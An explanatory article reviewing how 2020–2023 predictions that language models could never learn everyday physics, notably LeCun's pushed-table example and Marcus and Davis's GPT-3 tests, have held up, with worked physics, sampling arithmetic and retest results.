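# How predictions that language models could never learn everyday physics have fared

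## What was predicted, and what would prove a prediction wrong?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the web, until it can predict the next word fairly well. They usually then train it further to answer questions. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in late 2022, runs on such models.

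Between 2020 and 2023, as language models became fluent, several prominent researchers argued that this fluency hid their ignorance of the physical world. The researchers deliberately used everyday examples, such as a dining table wider than a doorway, clothes drying in the sun, and an object resting on a table that somebody pushes. Some only showed that the model available at the time got such examples wrong. Others said that its successors would too, or that no system trained on text could ever do better. Later models can disprove some of these claims but not others.

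Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, told The New Yorker that perfect prediction of the next word would be equivalent to understanding. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, quoted and rejected this claim in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020. He wrote that people do predict words as they listen, but that comprehension lies in working out what has happened, and prediction is only part of that.

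### How a model learns, and why its answers vary

The philosopher Jacob Browning and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, describe the main training stage in *AI and the limits of language* (2022). The training program hides the rest of a passage, the model guesses the next word, and the program corrects bad guesses. A model consists largely of adjustable numbers called parameters, and each correction changes them slightly to raise the score of the word that actually came next, without anyone entering rules about cups or tables. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion.

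Learning to predict text still gives a model some knowledge. Marcus gave GPT-2 the words "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" and it continued with "Greek", though no engineer had supplied a list of cities and their languages. Browning and LeCun, both sceptics, agree that a system that must predict a puzzle's answer has to learn some of the skill of solving it, because a puzzle has few right answers and endless wrong ones, but they dispute how deep that skill goes.

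At each step the model produces a score for every word in its vocabulary, "maybe 100,000 or so" by LeCun's estimate in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from January 2022. (Strictly, the units are words or pieces of words.) Software then turns the scores into probabilities. If word *i* has the score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is a setting called the temperature. The software draws a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again, a procedure known as sampling. Take a toy vocabulary of two words, with scores of 3 and 1. At a temperature of 1 the higher-scoring word comes up 88% of the time, at 2 only 73%, and at 0.5 about 98%. Near zero the software picks the top word practically every time, which makes answers repeatable and does nothing to make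 them right.

In Mind Matters' *The AI Illusion* (2022), Gary Smith, an economist at Pomona College, describes asking GPT-3 four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. Two answers were yes, one was no, and one was a question about whether he had a TV. Smith attributed the variation to a wish to avoid sounding scripted. A simpler explanation is that GPT-3 samples its answers, and the probabilities did not strongly favour any one of them. His complaint still holds, because a model that reliably understood stairs would give "no" nearly all the probability.

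A model that answers a question correctly 70% of the time has about a 66% chance of getting it wrong at least once in three tries (1 − 0.7³). A critic and an enthusiast can therefore truthfully report opposite results from the same model by choosing which answer to publish.

Post-training follows the main stage of training. People write good answers to sample questions or rate the model's answers, and developers train the model towards the answers people prefer. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for this work on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, according to a company description that Smith quotes. Developers also use automatic rewards. The model attempts a sum or a piece of code, a program checks the result, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. Progress in AI increasingly depends on post-training, according to the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, as summarised in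 heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

Post-training complicates any later test of the predictions, because a model that has learned from human ratings has learned from more than raw text. Developers could also use post-training for targeted patching, which means training or editing a system so that it answers particular published examples without improving on similar ones.

A model's training cutoff is the date after which little or no text entered its main training data. On 18 July 2023, a writer for Skeptic asked ChatGPT for that day's date and got 8 November 2021. Cutoffs matter because once an article prints a trick question with its answer, both may end up in the next model's training data. Researchers call this contamination, and it means that a right answer may be mere recall. A question that first appeared after the cutoff is safer evidence, although it can still enter through post-training.

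### Everyday physics

Everyday physics is what people know, without studying physics, about how ordinary objects move, fit, support one another, spill and break. A full mug spills if it is turned upside down. A suitcase too tall for the boot of a car may fit on its side. A wine glass that falls on tiles will probably break, but on thick carpet it may well not. LeCun's example is a driver beside a cliff, who knows without trying it that turning the wheel towards the edge would send the car over.

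Critics had good reason to focus on everyday physics, because people seldom write down what everybody already knows. A system that learns only from what people write ought to be weakest on such knowledge. In *Why AI Is Incredibly Smart and Shockingly Stupid* (2023), Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, compares the unspoken rules about how the world works to dark matter, because they shape what people say without appearing in it. Critics often said that language models lacked a world model, an internal representation of a situation that a system can use to predict what will happen in it.

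### Demonstrations, forecasts and impossibility claims

In August 2020 Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, gave GPT-3 the opening of a story about a dinner party and a table too wide for the doorway. The model's solution was to "cut the door in half and remove the top half" (Marcus and Davis 2020, *GPT-3, Bloviator*). This is a failure demonstration, a published example of a particular model answering wrongly. It is not itself a prediction, and no later model can refute it, because it records something that happened.

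A demonstrated failure can still be unrepresentative. Marcus and Davis acknowledged that GPT-3 correctly answered another of their questions, about mixing fruit juices, once they recast it as a multiple-choice problem with a long preamble. An optimist would say that GPT-3 already had the knowledge and that the original wording had kept it from answering correctly. Marcus and Davis replied that nobody can tell in advance which wording will work, which is a fair objection from anyone who has to rely on the answer.

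A stronger prediction is that larger or later models of the same kind will keep failing at a class of problems. Before GPT-4 was released, Marcus offered a bet in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022) that, given unrestricted access to the model, he and Davis would find "lots of examples of failures in physical reasoning" within a day, along with failures in reasoning about time and causes.

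An impossibility claim is a claim that no model of a given kind can ever learn something, however large it becomes. LeCun made one about the object on the pushed table when he said that a machine trained purely from text, however powerful, was "never going to learn about this".

Different evidence would refute the two predictions. LeCun predicted that no model of a certain kind would learn a particular physical fact. A single model that has learned it would prove him wrong, provided that the model really is of that kind and that its right answers don't come from luck or memorised text. Marcus predicted that every later model would get some problems in a certain class wrong. A model could solve many of those problems without refuting this, as long as critics could still find others it gets wrong. To refute it, capable people would have to search hard for problems in the class that a later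 model gets wrong, and find none or too few to count as "lots".

People on both sides recognised at the time that a newer model's success on an old example does not prove a sceptic wrong. The blogger Scott Alexander, who had put Marcus's old examples to a newer model, stressed this in *My Bet* (2022) by comparing the case with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that says hello whenever a user types the word, even an hour into a conversation. A second version could fix that and still have nothing like real intelligence. Alexander argued only that examples the next model solves had never been good evidence that a deep quality was missing. The sceptic Steven Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more examples...*, doubted that bigger models would avoid all the published blunders, and added that even if they did, this would not show them to be approaching human-like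 general intelligence.

Marcus similarly distinguished the "specific strings" he and Davis had tested from the general weakness they were meant to reveal. The distinction is sound, but a critic can use it to dismiss any number of successes, and then no result could prove the forecast wrong. The forecast should therefore also be judged by how many failures remain and how much effort it takes to find them.

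### The claims in order of date

- July 2020: the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on the form of language "has a priori no way to learn meaning" (Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*).
- August 2020: Marcus and Davis publish GPT-3's errors in physical and other reasoning and conclude that more data does not produce trustworthy intelligence.
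- January 2022: Smith uses GPT-3's answers to argue that statistics do not amount to understanding.
- January 2022: LeCun says that training on text alone will never teach a machine that an object moves with the table under it.
- Mid-2022: Marcus offers his bet that GPT-4 will still fail often at physical reasoning.
- August 2022: Browning and LeCun write that a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence, even by "the heat death of the universe".
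- March 2023: the linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull write that understanding "cannot" arise while programs like ChatGPT dominate the field (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023), in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*).
- April 2023: Choi shows three everyday failures of GPT-4 and calls such lapses "an unavoidable side effect" of training by brute-force scale.

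### How to score them

Scoring starts with the wording: what exactly did the claimant say, of which kind of system, and by when?

Whether a result counts against a prediction depends partly on the kind of system the prediction covers. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings of text. A model further trained on human ratings falls outside that definition, so its success would not strictly refute them. LeCun's claim concerns language models trained without images, video or robot data, so a model also trained on video cannot settle it. Marcus assumed that GPT-4 would have basically the same architecture as its predecessor and be trained on more data.

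Deadlines vary just as much. Marcus gave himself a day, while LeCun spoke of a "GPT 5000", which in effect sets no deadline. A success could therefore refute LeCun at any time, but he could never be proved right by a failure.

Each claim then gets separate verdicts on its example, the class of problems the example represented, and its author's explanation for the failure.

| Verdict on | Failed | Held so far | Not testable as worded |
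|---|---|---|---|
| The example | A system of the kind named answers it reliably | Such systems still get it wrong | The claimant named no question that anyone could put to a model |
| The class of problems | Models also solve altered and new problems, and a serious search finds few errors | Searches keep finding errors of the predicted sort | The wording sets no limits to the class |
| The stated reason | A system with the supposed defect succeeds anyway | Systems succeed only after developers remove the defect | No possible answer from a model would count against it |

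Retesting a published example on a later model is enough to check a prediction about that example alone. Checking a prediction about the whole class of problems requires altered versions of the example, changed so that the memorised answer is wrong or unhelpful, as well as questions that the older model got right. Davis pointed out that Alexander had retested only questions that the older model got wrong, so his method could reveal improvement but not backsliding.

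The critics agreed about the failures but disagreed about the cause, so their reasons need to be judged separately from their predictions. LeCun argued that text holds too little information about the world, and he expected learning from video to open a path to physical common sense. Marcus had already called that excuse "absurd" in The Gradient, since readers picture whole scenes from six printed words. He blamed the absence of cognitive models of the world and looked to hybrids of neural networks with explicit symbols. A text-only model that mastered everyday physics would refute LeCun's reason. It would not settle Marcus's, because correct answers alone would not show whether the model had built such a representation internally. Choi was less certain than the word "unavoidable" suggests. When her host pressed her on whether scale alone might suffice, she answered that "we don't yet know".

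Some of the reasons cannot be tested. Chomsky and colleagues distinguish predicting that a dropped apple will fall from explaining why it falls, and they deny that machine learning can explain. They did not ask any model about the apple. A correct answer would not change their view, because they dismiss correct predictions made without explanations as "pseudoscience" and give no test for telling a real explanation from a recited one. Bender and Koller's claim that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test" is also hard to disprove, since a defender can say that any test a model passes is not sensitive enough. But their paper also includes a case that anyone can try, in which a woman running from a bear with a couple of sticks asks how to defend herself. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a version of her plea in December 2019, and it generated the reply, "You're not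 going to get away with this!"

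## Did language models learn that an object moves with the table it rests on?

LeCun's claim should be the easiest of the impossibility claims to check, because it concerns a single fact that every adult knows. He made it in January 2022, about 58 minutes into episode 258 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, while explaining why he expected more from video than from text.

In LeCun's example, somebody puts an object on a table and pushes the table. He said it is "completely obvious" to a listener that the object will move with the table, because it is sitting on it. But he believed that no text in the world explains this, so a machine trained on text would never learn it, even if it were as powerful as a "GPT 5000".

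For decades, the makers of Cyc have tried to give a computer common sense by writing down everyday facts for it. LeCun called that approach "basically hopeless". Fridman wondered whether ten million such facts might at least give a machine a head start, as a parent's guidance does for a child. LeCun answered that cats know this kind of physics too, and that they learn it the way people do. That is a good reason to think that language isn't necessary for learning this physics, but it doesn't show that the physics can't be learned from language.

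### The argument

Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A machine trained purely from text can learn a physical fact only if some text explains that fact.
2. No text explains that an object on a pushed table moves with the table.
3. So a machine trained purely from text can never learn this, however powerful it is.

LeCun never stated the first step, but his conclusion depends on it. If a model could infer an unwritten fact from what people do write, it wouldn't matter if no text said that an object moves with the table it rests on.

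He stated the second step with the qualifier "I believe". Nobody could check it against everything ever written, but it was probably false when he said it. Physics teachers have long set exercises about a crate on the back of an accelerating truck, and the worked solutions explain that friction carries the crate along. The same physics applies to an object on a moving table. The step has certainly been false since the podcast's transcript went online, because the transcript includes a statement of what happens to the object.

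### When an object does and doesn't move with the table

LeCun's explanation, that the object moves because it is sitting on the table, leaves out friction. If the table top were perfectly slippery, the object would stay where it was in the room while the table slid out from under it.

To keep up with a table whose acceleration is *a*, an object of mass *m* needs a forward force of *m* × *a*. Friction is the only thing that can supply it, and the most it can supply is μ × *m* × *g*. Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s², and μ is the coefficient of friction, a number that expresses how well the two surfaces grip each other. The object therefore stays in its place on the table as long as

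*m a* ≤ μ *m g*, or more simply *a* ≤ μ *g*

The mass cancels out, so the maximum acceleration before the mug slips is the same for a heavy mug as for a light one. With a coefficient of friction of 0.4, that limit is 0.4 × 9.8, or about 3.9 m/s². Ordinary pushes stay well below it. For example, a table that reaches half a metre per second in half a second accelerates at 1 m/s², so the mug moves with it, as LeCun said.

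Other pushes and objects give different results. The figures below use a friction coefficient of 0.4 until an object slips and 0.3 while it slides.

| Situation | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody jerks the table up to 0.5 m/s in a twentieth of a second, with a mug on it | The mug moves forward, but ends up about 3 cm further back on the table | The table accelerates at 10 m/s², while sliding friction gives the mug only 2.9 m/s² until it catches up |
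| The table is moving at 0.5 m/s when it hits a wall | The mug slides on for about 4 cm | Friction needs that distance to stop it |
| A solid block 30 cm tall and 6 cm wide stands on a table that accelerates at 3 m/s² | The block topples backwards | It tips at *g* × 6/30, or about 2 m/s², which is less than it would take to make it slide |
| A solid ball rests on a table that accelerates at 1 m/s² | After one second the ball has rolled 36 cm towards the back of the table | The ball gains speed at only two sevenths of the table's rate |
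| Somebody whips a tablecloth from under a plate in a tenth of a second | The plate moves 1.5 cm with the cloth, then stops within about the same distance | Friction has too little time to give the plate much speed |

The ball rests on the table just as the mug does, and the push is just as gentle, but the ball can roll. A friction force *f* at the bottom of a ball of mass *m* accelerates its centre at *f*/*m*. It also spins the ball, which for a solid sphere accelerates the lowest point by a further 5*f*/2*m*. If the ball doesn't slip, its lowest point must have the same acceleration as the table, *a*, so *a* = 7*f*/2*m* and the centre accelerates at 2*a*/7.

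A good answer to LeCun's question therefore gives friction as the reason the object moves, and mentions that a violent push or a round object would change the outcome. LeCun asked only for the everyday fact, so a model that supplied it would refute him. But the bare answer is weak evidence of anything more, because the object either moves with the table or stays behind, and a model that guessed would be right about half the time. Asking about the mug and the ball together would better test whether a model had learned the physics, because a model that had merely learned to associate "on the table" with "moves with the table" would get the ball wrong.

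### Published tests

LeCun's famous claim about the table has had very little testing in print. He didn't report asking any model about it in 2022, so his example didn't demonstrate a failure, and GPT-3 may already have been able to answer correctly.

The best-known case against LeCun is a marginal note in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. *Situational Awareness* argues that AI models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and it lists predictions by sceptics that later models had overturned. According to the note, LeCun predicted that even GPT-5000 wouldn't be able to reason about physical interactions with the real world, and GPT-4 "obviously does it with ease a year later". The note links to a May 2023 post on X but contains no question, no answer from GPT-4 and no count of how often GPT-4 was right.

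Aschenbrenner also broadened LeCun's claim from one fact about one table to reasoning about physical interactions in general. A model could know all about the table and still lack most of that ability. The same note mentions the economist Bryan Caplan, who bet in January 2023 that no AI would get an A on his midterm exams by 2029. GPT-4 earned one soon after its release that spring. Caplan's bet had fixed questions, a grade and a deadline. Aschenbrenner cites no comparable test for LeCun's prediction and relies on the word "obviously".

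GPT-4 is also an imperfect test of LeCun's prediction, since he spoke only of machines trained purely from text and GPT-4 isn't clearly one of them. OpenAI had not disclosed its architecture, but the model could take images as input, as Joublin, Ceravola and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *A Glimpse in ChatGPT Capabilities and its impact for AI research*. However, in June 2023, three months after GPT-4's release, LeCun told the VivaTech conference in Paris that the AI systems of the day did not understand reality "because they are purely trained on text", as Citi Newsroom reported from CNBC's coverage. He could hardly explain GPT-4's failures that way and then discount its success because it wasn't text-only.

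Joublin and colleagues at the Honda Research Institute Europe saw the range of abilities in ChatGPT and GPT-4 as a strong sign of approaching general intelligence, but they accepted that such models struggle with embodied knowledge, the kind people get from having and using a body. This was close to LeCun's diagnosis, except that they did not say models could never acquire such knowledge.

Nobody seems to have put the jerk, ball and tablecloth questions to named models as a set and published the answers. Those answers would be far more informative than another retelling of the original question.

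### LeCun's later statements

A year after his table example, LeCun chose a different one. On Big Technology Podcast's *Is ChatGPT A Step Toward Human-Level AI?*, released on 25 January 2023, he held up a sheet of paper and predicted that ChatGPT wouldn't know what would happen if he let go with one hand. According to TheWrap's *Do Chatbots Get Us Any Closer to Human-Level Artificial Intelligence?*, ChatGPT answered that the sheet would tip or turn towards the hand that had let go. LeCun's sheet moved towards the hand that still held it, and the article called ChatGPT's answer "dead wrong".

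That is slightly harsh, because when one hand lets go, the free side of the sheet drops, so the paper does tilt down on that side before it swings beneath the other hand. But ChatGPT left out the swing, which is the part anyone watching would mention, so the prediction was right for that model on that occasion.

LeCun added that he could produce "a huge stack of similar situations", none of which any text describes. This is much harder to refute than the table claim, because he can respond to every right answer with another example. But once he gives an example publicly, some text does describe it. TheWrap joked that its own article might have ended the shortage of writing about how a half-released sheet moves.

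By March 2024, when he returned to Fridman's show, LeCun had softened his wording. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Fridman asked whether a machine could build a deep understanding of the world by prediction. LeCun answered that it probably could, but that predicting words would "most probably" not be enough. He accepted that a model can probably learn from reading that nobody gets from New York to Paris by snapping their fingers, but he thought it might fail on more complex cases of the same kind if it had never encountered them.

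Fridman argued that if he knocked over a cup, people would make fun of him, assuming in their jokes that cups fall and mugs break. He suggested that a machine could work out how gravity works from a trillion such jokes. LeCun replied that "most of" what babies find out about such things is not present in text. In 2022 he had said that the information about the table was "just not present in any text". Under the new wording, the table could be an exception, although neither man mentioned it in this exchange.

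LeCun also had a calculation to support his view. He estimated that a language model trains on about 10¹³ word pieces of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerve carries 20 million bytes a second, as LeCun assumed, the child has received

16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

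That is more than 50 times as much as the model. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, checked these figures and found a lower estimate for the optic nerve, about 2 million bytes a second. At that rate, the child would take in only about six times as much data as the model. The post added that what a child sees probably contains orders of magnitude less information than the raw byte count suggests.

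The calculation doesn't support the claim about the table, whichever figure is right. A sentence stating that objects on a pushed table move with it takes up fewer than a hundred bytes, so we can't tell from the total volume of text whether it includes that sentence or an equivalent one.

LeCun's position changed most in Big Technology Podcast's *Why Can't AI Make Its Own Discoveries?* (2025). He still said that language models had learned from "purely text" knowledge and denied that making them larger would lead to human-level AI. But he now thought that models with enough training data might answer any question a reasonable person would ask, so that using one would feel like having a PhD beside you. He attributed this to a gigantic memory. He said AI companies were talking about hiring thousands of people to write more data, partly to "plug the holes" in their models' knowledge.

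In 2022 LeCun said that no text-trained machine would ever learn what happens to a mug when somebody pushes the table it rests on. By 2025 he expected such machines to give the answer, but had a reason for not being impressed. The two positions are consistent only if somebody has written the missing fact down for the models in the meantime, and that would need evidence of its own.

*Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation between LeCun and the Google executive James Manyika, contains a fuller version of the same explanation. LeCun says that developers train models on expert answers to common questions, but the supply of possible questions is endless. Sooner or later, he says, a user asks something outside the training set, and a system that had seemed brilliant turns out not to know "a super basic notion". He is predicting that such errors will persist,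 and this is a better forecast than the claim about the table because it also predicts where they will occur. Models should do well on familiar wordings and badly on unfamiliar versions of the same problem.

LeCun has not softened his public tone. On 1 April 2026 he told an audience that AI systems which manipulate language are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He added that almost none of the systems now acting in the world could predict the consequences of their actions. By then he was executive chairman of AMI Labs, a company that had raised more than $1 billion to build AI around world models. He has a commercial interest in language models failing, though he held the same opinion for years before he had the company.

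"Completely helpless" is too strong. In *Embodied GPT-5.1* (2026), a small exploratory study, GPT-5.1 steered a robot and correctly inferred where an object must be after the robot's forward movement had taken it out of the camera's view. In its other task, knocking down a penguin figure, it reversed after a collision to see whether the penguin had fallen, and struck again if necessary. One model's performance on a handful of tasks is thin evidence of general competence. GPT-5.1 had trained on images as well as text, so its success doesn't show what text alone can teach.

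### Has the claim failed?

LeCun does not appear to have withdrawn or defended the table example since. Under the scoring rule, the example fails if a system of the kind he named answers the question reliably. Nobody has published the repeated answers from a text-only model that would settle this. There is even less evidence that such systems still get it wrong, because nobody has published a wrong answer to the table question from any model. In 2025, LeCun himself expected models to handle any reasonable question. The example has therefore almost certainly failed, though the evidence is poorly documented.

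A proper test would be cheap to run. It would involve asking a model trained on text alone, preferably one whose training ended before the podcast, the same question many times in different wordings. Twenty right answers out of twenty would show with 95% confidence that the model is right at least 86% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Adding questions about the ball and the tablecloth would show whether the model had learned more than a phrase.

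Even a perfect score would not settle whether LeCun's reason is correct. If a text-only model knows what happens to the mug, one of the first two steps in his argument is wrong, but the right answer doesn't reveal which. The fact may have been in the text already, in passages about crates and trucks. In that case LeCun chose a bad example, and could still be right that models never learn what nobody has written down. Or the model may have worked the fact out from sentences about other things. Then the unstated first step is wrong, which threatens his whole case against learning from text.

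## What became of the examples that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong?

Hardly anyone has published a test of LeCun's table, but several people have tried Marcus and Davis's examples on newer models and published the answers. Four of the best-known examples concern everyday physics: a water bottle that breaks, an anvil dropped on a foot, a dining table wider than a doorway, and a glass of lemonade stirred with a cigarette. A user of the forum LessWrong reported in 2023 that GPT-4 got all four right, but GPT-3 had already got two of them right in Marcus and Davis's own published tests in 2020.

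### The GPT-2 examples

For his January 2020 essay, Marcus gave GPT-2 the openings of sentences to finish. In one, a water bottle breaks and all the water comes out, "leaving roughly". GPT-2 continued with "6-8 drops of beer", according to the copy in *My Bet*. A few drops is a sensible amount to find in a broken bottle, but they should be water. When the opening was about dropping an anvil on your foot, GPT-2 wrote that the foot would tend to "cramp up, so it's a good idea to do these slowly", which reads like advice for a stretching exercise.

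Most of the other examples had little to do with physics. Marcus had GPT-2 count trophies and cookies, finish a sentence about drinking hydrochloric acid, and name the language of someone who grew up in Hamburg. A question about keys left in a pub is borderline because it depends on knowing that objects stay where people leave them.

Marcus concluded in The Gradient that GPT-2 could not follow a simple sequence of events, and reported that it scored about 20.6% on a pilot benchmark he had presented the month before. He called GPT-2 an experiment in learning from data alone that had failed "so far", and thought it was time to consider investing in other approaches. He did not predict how GPT-3 would do on the same sentences.

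### The 157 tests of GPT-3

Marcus and Davis printed six failures in their August 2020 article, *GPT-3, Bloviator*, two of which involve physical reasoning. In one, GPT-3 proposed sawing a door in half to get a dining table through. In the other, the narrator has no spoon and stirs some lemonade with a cigarette. GPT-3 wrote that this was a bad idea "because it kept falling on the floor", then described the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. The other four concerned a mixture of fruit juices, a lawyer's clothes, a birthday present and some dry cleaning.

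OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests for them. They published the whole log in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020). They marked the 157 tests as 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, meaning answers that were nearly right or just barely possible. Few critics or enthusiasts are this open about how they select examples, and the log lets anyone check how typical the six printed failures were.

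The log can't be used to measure how good GPT-3 was. Marcus and Davis wrote the prompts to be hard. They first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped every prompt the game handled reasonably, without recording how many. Some of the remaining prompts contain typos, and others are nearly identical. Marcus and Davis called their own totals "essentially meaningless" and firmly discouraged researchers from using the log to measure progress in common sense.

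The log is more useful as a record of how much GPT-3's answers varied. Summers-Stay ran nearly every prompt twice, first at temperature 0, where chance plays no part, and then at temperature 0.7. In the second run, the software drew only from the most likely words that together made up 90% of the probability, and it lowered the scores of words that GPT-3 had already used often.

Marcus and Davis classified 43 of the tests as physical reasoning. By their grading, GPT-3 succeeded in 17, failed in 22 and gave a flawed answer in 4. It did much better at temperature 0 (12 successes in 22 tests) than with random sampling (5 in 21).

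Both of the physical examples in the article failed at one setting and passed at the other. At temperature 0, GPT-3's answer involved sawing the door in half, but with sampling it wrote that you would have to take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. In the cigarette example, the sampled answer changed the subject to the cremation business, while at temperature 0 GPT-3 wrote that the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass. Marcus and Davis accepted that too, which was rather generous because a cigarette is much narrower than a glass.

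GPT-3's success often depended on the setting. Summers-Stay ran 21 prompts about everyday physics at both settings. GPT-3 succeeded at both on three prompts, failed at both on seven, and succeeded at only one setting on the other eleven. An enthusiast could therefore have reported 14 successes by publishing the better answer to each prompt, and a critic could have reported 3 by publishing the worse.

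The seven examples that GPT-3 failed twice are the best evidence in the log that it lacked some everyday physics. In one, the narrator's belt breaks and he thinks of using a rubber band, but then realises there is a problem. A rubber band is far too short to go round a person's waist, but both times GPT-3 wrote that the narrator didn't have one. In another, a fourth-grader considers borrowing his father's trousers, and neither answer mentioned that they would be too big. Two more involved eating soup without a spoon, and the other three involved a sack of flour.

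Marcus and Davis group their examples loosely. Physical reasoning includes a Thomas Mann passage about a dog chasing a hare, while several questions about whether things fit come under spatial reasoning. In one of those, somebody wants to mail a circular piece of fabric eight inches across in a box measuring five inches by five by two. GPT-3's sampled answer was to fold the fabric in half, but it would still be eight inches long, and the longest straight line inside the box is √(5² + 5² + 2²), or about 7.3 inches. Folding it again would make a quarter circle with four-inch sides, which would fit easily. GPT-3 succeeded in two of the eight tests about fitting a plate, some fabric or a jigsaw puzzle into a container.

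### Retests on GPT-3

People began trying Marcus's GPT-2 examples on GPT-3 almost as soon as they got access to it. Gwern (2020), in *GPT 3*, described experiments from that June, some on logic and common sense. A LessWrong user then tried several of Marcus's examples on GPT-3, reported that it had handled them all well, and added that Gwern had already done this more thoroughly, with the same results.

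However, the LessWrong user changed the prompt to an interview with the physicist Stephen Hawking, whom it described as a very smart man who answers questions clearly and correctly. Answering as Hawking, GPT-3 wrote that a dropped anvil would crush the foot. It also wrote that three plates with one cookie on each held eight cookies, then supplied the interviewer's next line, which corrected the answer to three. "Handled well" therefore overstated the result. The anvil answer does show that GPT-3 could produce the right continuation when the prompt made a careful answer likely, but not that it would have done so with Marcus's wording.

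In June 2022, Alexander gave nine of Marcus's GPT-2 prompts, in their exact wording, to a newer version of GPT-3. He judged that it got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly the answers were graded. He was defending a bet that image generators would soon stop making silly mistakes, and he offered Marcus's old examples as a precedent. He also tried a similar prompt for each, in case OpenAI had corrected the published examples by hand, a suspicion that *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) had raised in March.

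Almost none of this improvement was in physics. The five clear successes concerned counting, acid and languages. For the broken bottle, the newer GPT-3 wrote that about a third of a litre was left, although according to the prompt all the water had come out. For the anvil, it wrote that the foot would tend to bleed. *My Bet* marks this as doubtful, which seems harsh, since a foot might well bleed. The model also placed the keys left at the pub in "my purse". Alexander argued that the word "now" in the prompt suggests that the keys have moved. When he asked directly where keys left on a table in a bar would be, the model answered correctly.

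He then tried the six failures from the 2020 article and scored the newer GPT-3 at 4.5 out of 6. It got both physical ones right, completing one by taking the legs off the dining table and the other by writing that cigarette ash had made the lemonade even more bitter. But these were the two prompts the original GPT-3 had also passed, at one setting or the other, two years earlier.

### The objection about backsliding

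Davis had objected that retesting only old failures can't show whether a model now fails examples it used to get right. To look for changes in both directions, Davis and Marcus ran 80 of their prompts on the newer version, text-davinci-002, in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022). They counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers, a success rate of 50%, up from 45%. Chance alone often produces a five-point difference in samples of this size.

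Davis and Marcus found that the newer model gave fewer bizarre answers and kept to the subject, and that its mistakes were subtler. They also found that it could fail where GPT-3 had succeeded. In 2020, GPT-3 correctly answered seven when asked how many frogs are on a log if there are six, two leave, and then three more arrive. The newer version answered five. Davis and Marcus explained that developers release a model if it does better on average on the measures they care about, and that nothing in the training guarantees that it will keep every earlier success.

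That point about how developers build these systems is sound, but in physics the size of the decline depends on which 2020 run one compares with. The table gives Davis and Marcus's marks for the same set of physical prompts.

| Run | Successes | Flawed | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, August 2020, temperature 0 | 12 | 1 | 9 |
| GPT-3, August 2020, sampled at 0.7 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| text-davinci-002, June 2022, sampled at 0.7 | 9 | 4 | 9 |

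The newer GPT-3 failed on six examples that the older model had got right at temperature 0, but succeeded on three others that the older model had got wrong. Compared with the sampled run from 2020, it got the same five examples right and four more. The sampled run is the fairer comparison, because Davis and Marcus also used a temperature of 0.7 in 2022. On that basis, the newer model was somewhat better at physics. But changing the older model's settings made more difference than two years of development.

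Marcus and Davis's grading is debatable. In 2020, GPT-3 wrote that a pen used to stir hot coffee started to melt, and they marked this as a success, although coffee isn't hot enough to melt most plastic pens. In 2022, the newer version wrote that the coffee spilled everywhere, and they marked it as a failure. The newer answers were also often longer, which left more room for mistakes. They failed one sensible reply about pouring soup into a napkin only because it went on to suggest asking the waiter for a fork.

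Davis and Marcus were more lenient about the dining table. The newer model advised turning the table sideways, so that it was perpendicular to the doorway. Suppose the table is 100 cm wide and 75 cm high, and the doorway is 80 cm wide. Turning the table on the floor won't help if 100 cm is its shorter side, but tipping it onto its edge will, because then only the 75 cm height has to fit between the door posts. The model never mentioned tipping, but they gave it the benefit of the doubt, as most readers probably would.

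Oddly, the two critics used the log to measure progress after discouraging everyone else from doing so. But they were answering someone who had drawn a conclusion from only six of its prompts, and they improved on that by rerunning nearly all the prompts in the log.

Davis had no trouble finding new failures either. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), he told GPT-3 that Sally's cow had died, asked when it would be alive again, and added "Let's think step by step", an instruction then popular because it improved results on some reasoning benchmarks. GPT-3 answered that the earliest date was nine months away. When he asked instead whether a dead cow called Bess would ever be alive again, it answered no, so the word "when" probably contributed to the error. Davis admitted that he had to some extent picked examples where GPT-3 failed, but said that they represented the majority of his experiments.

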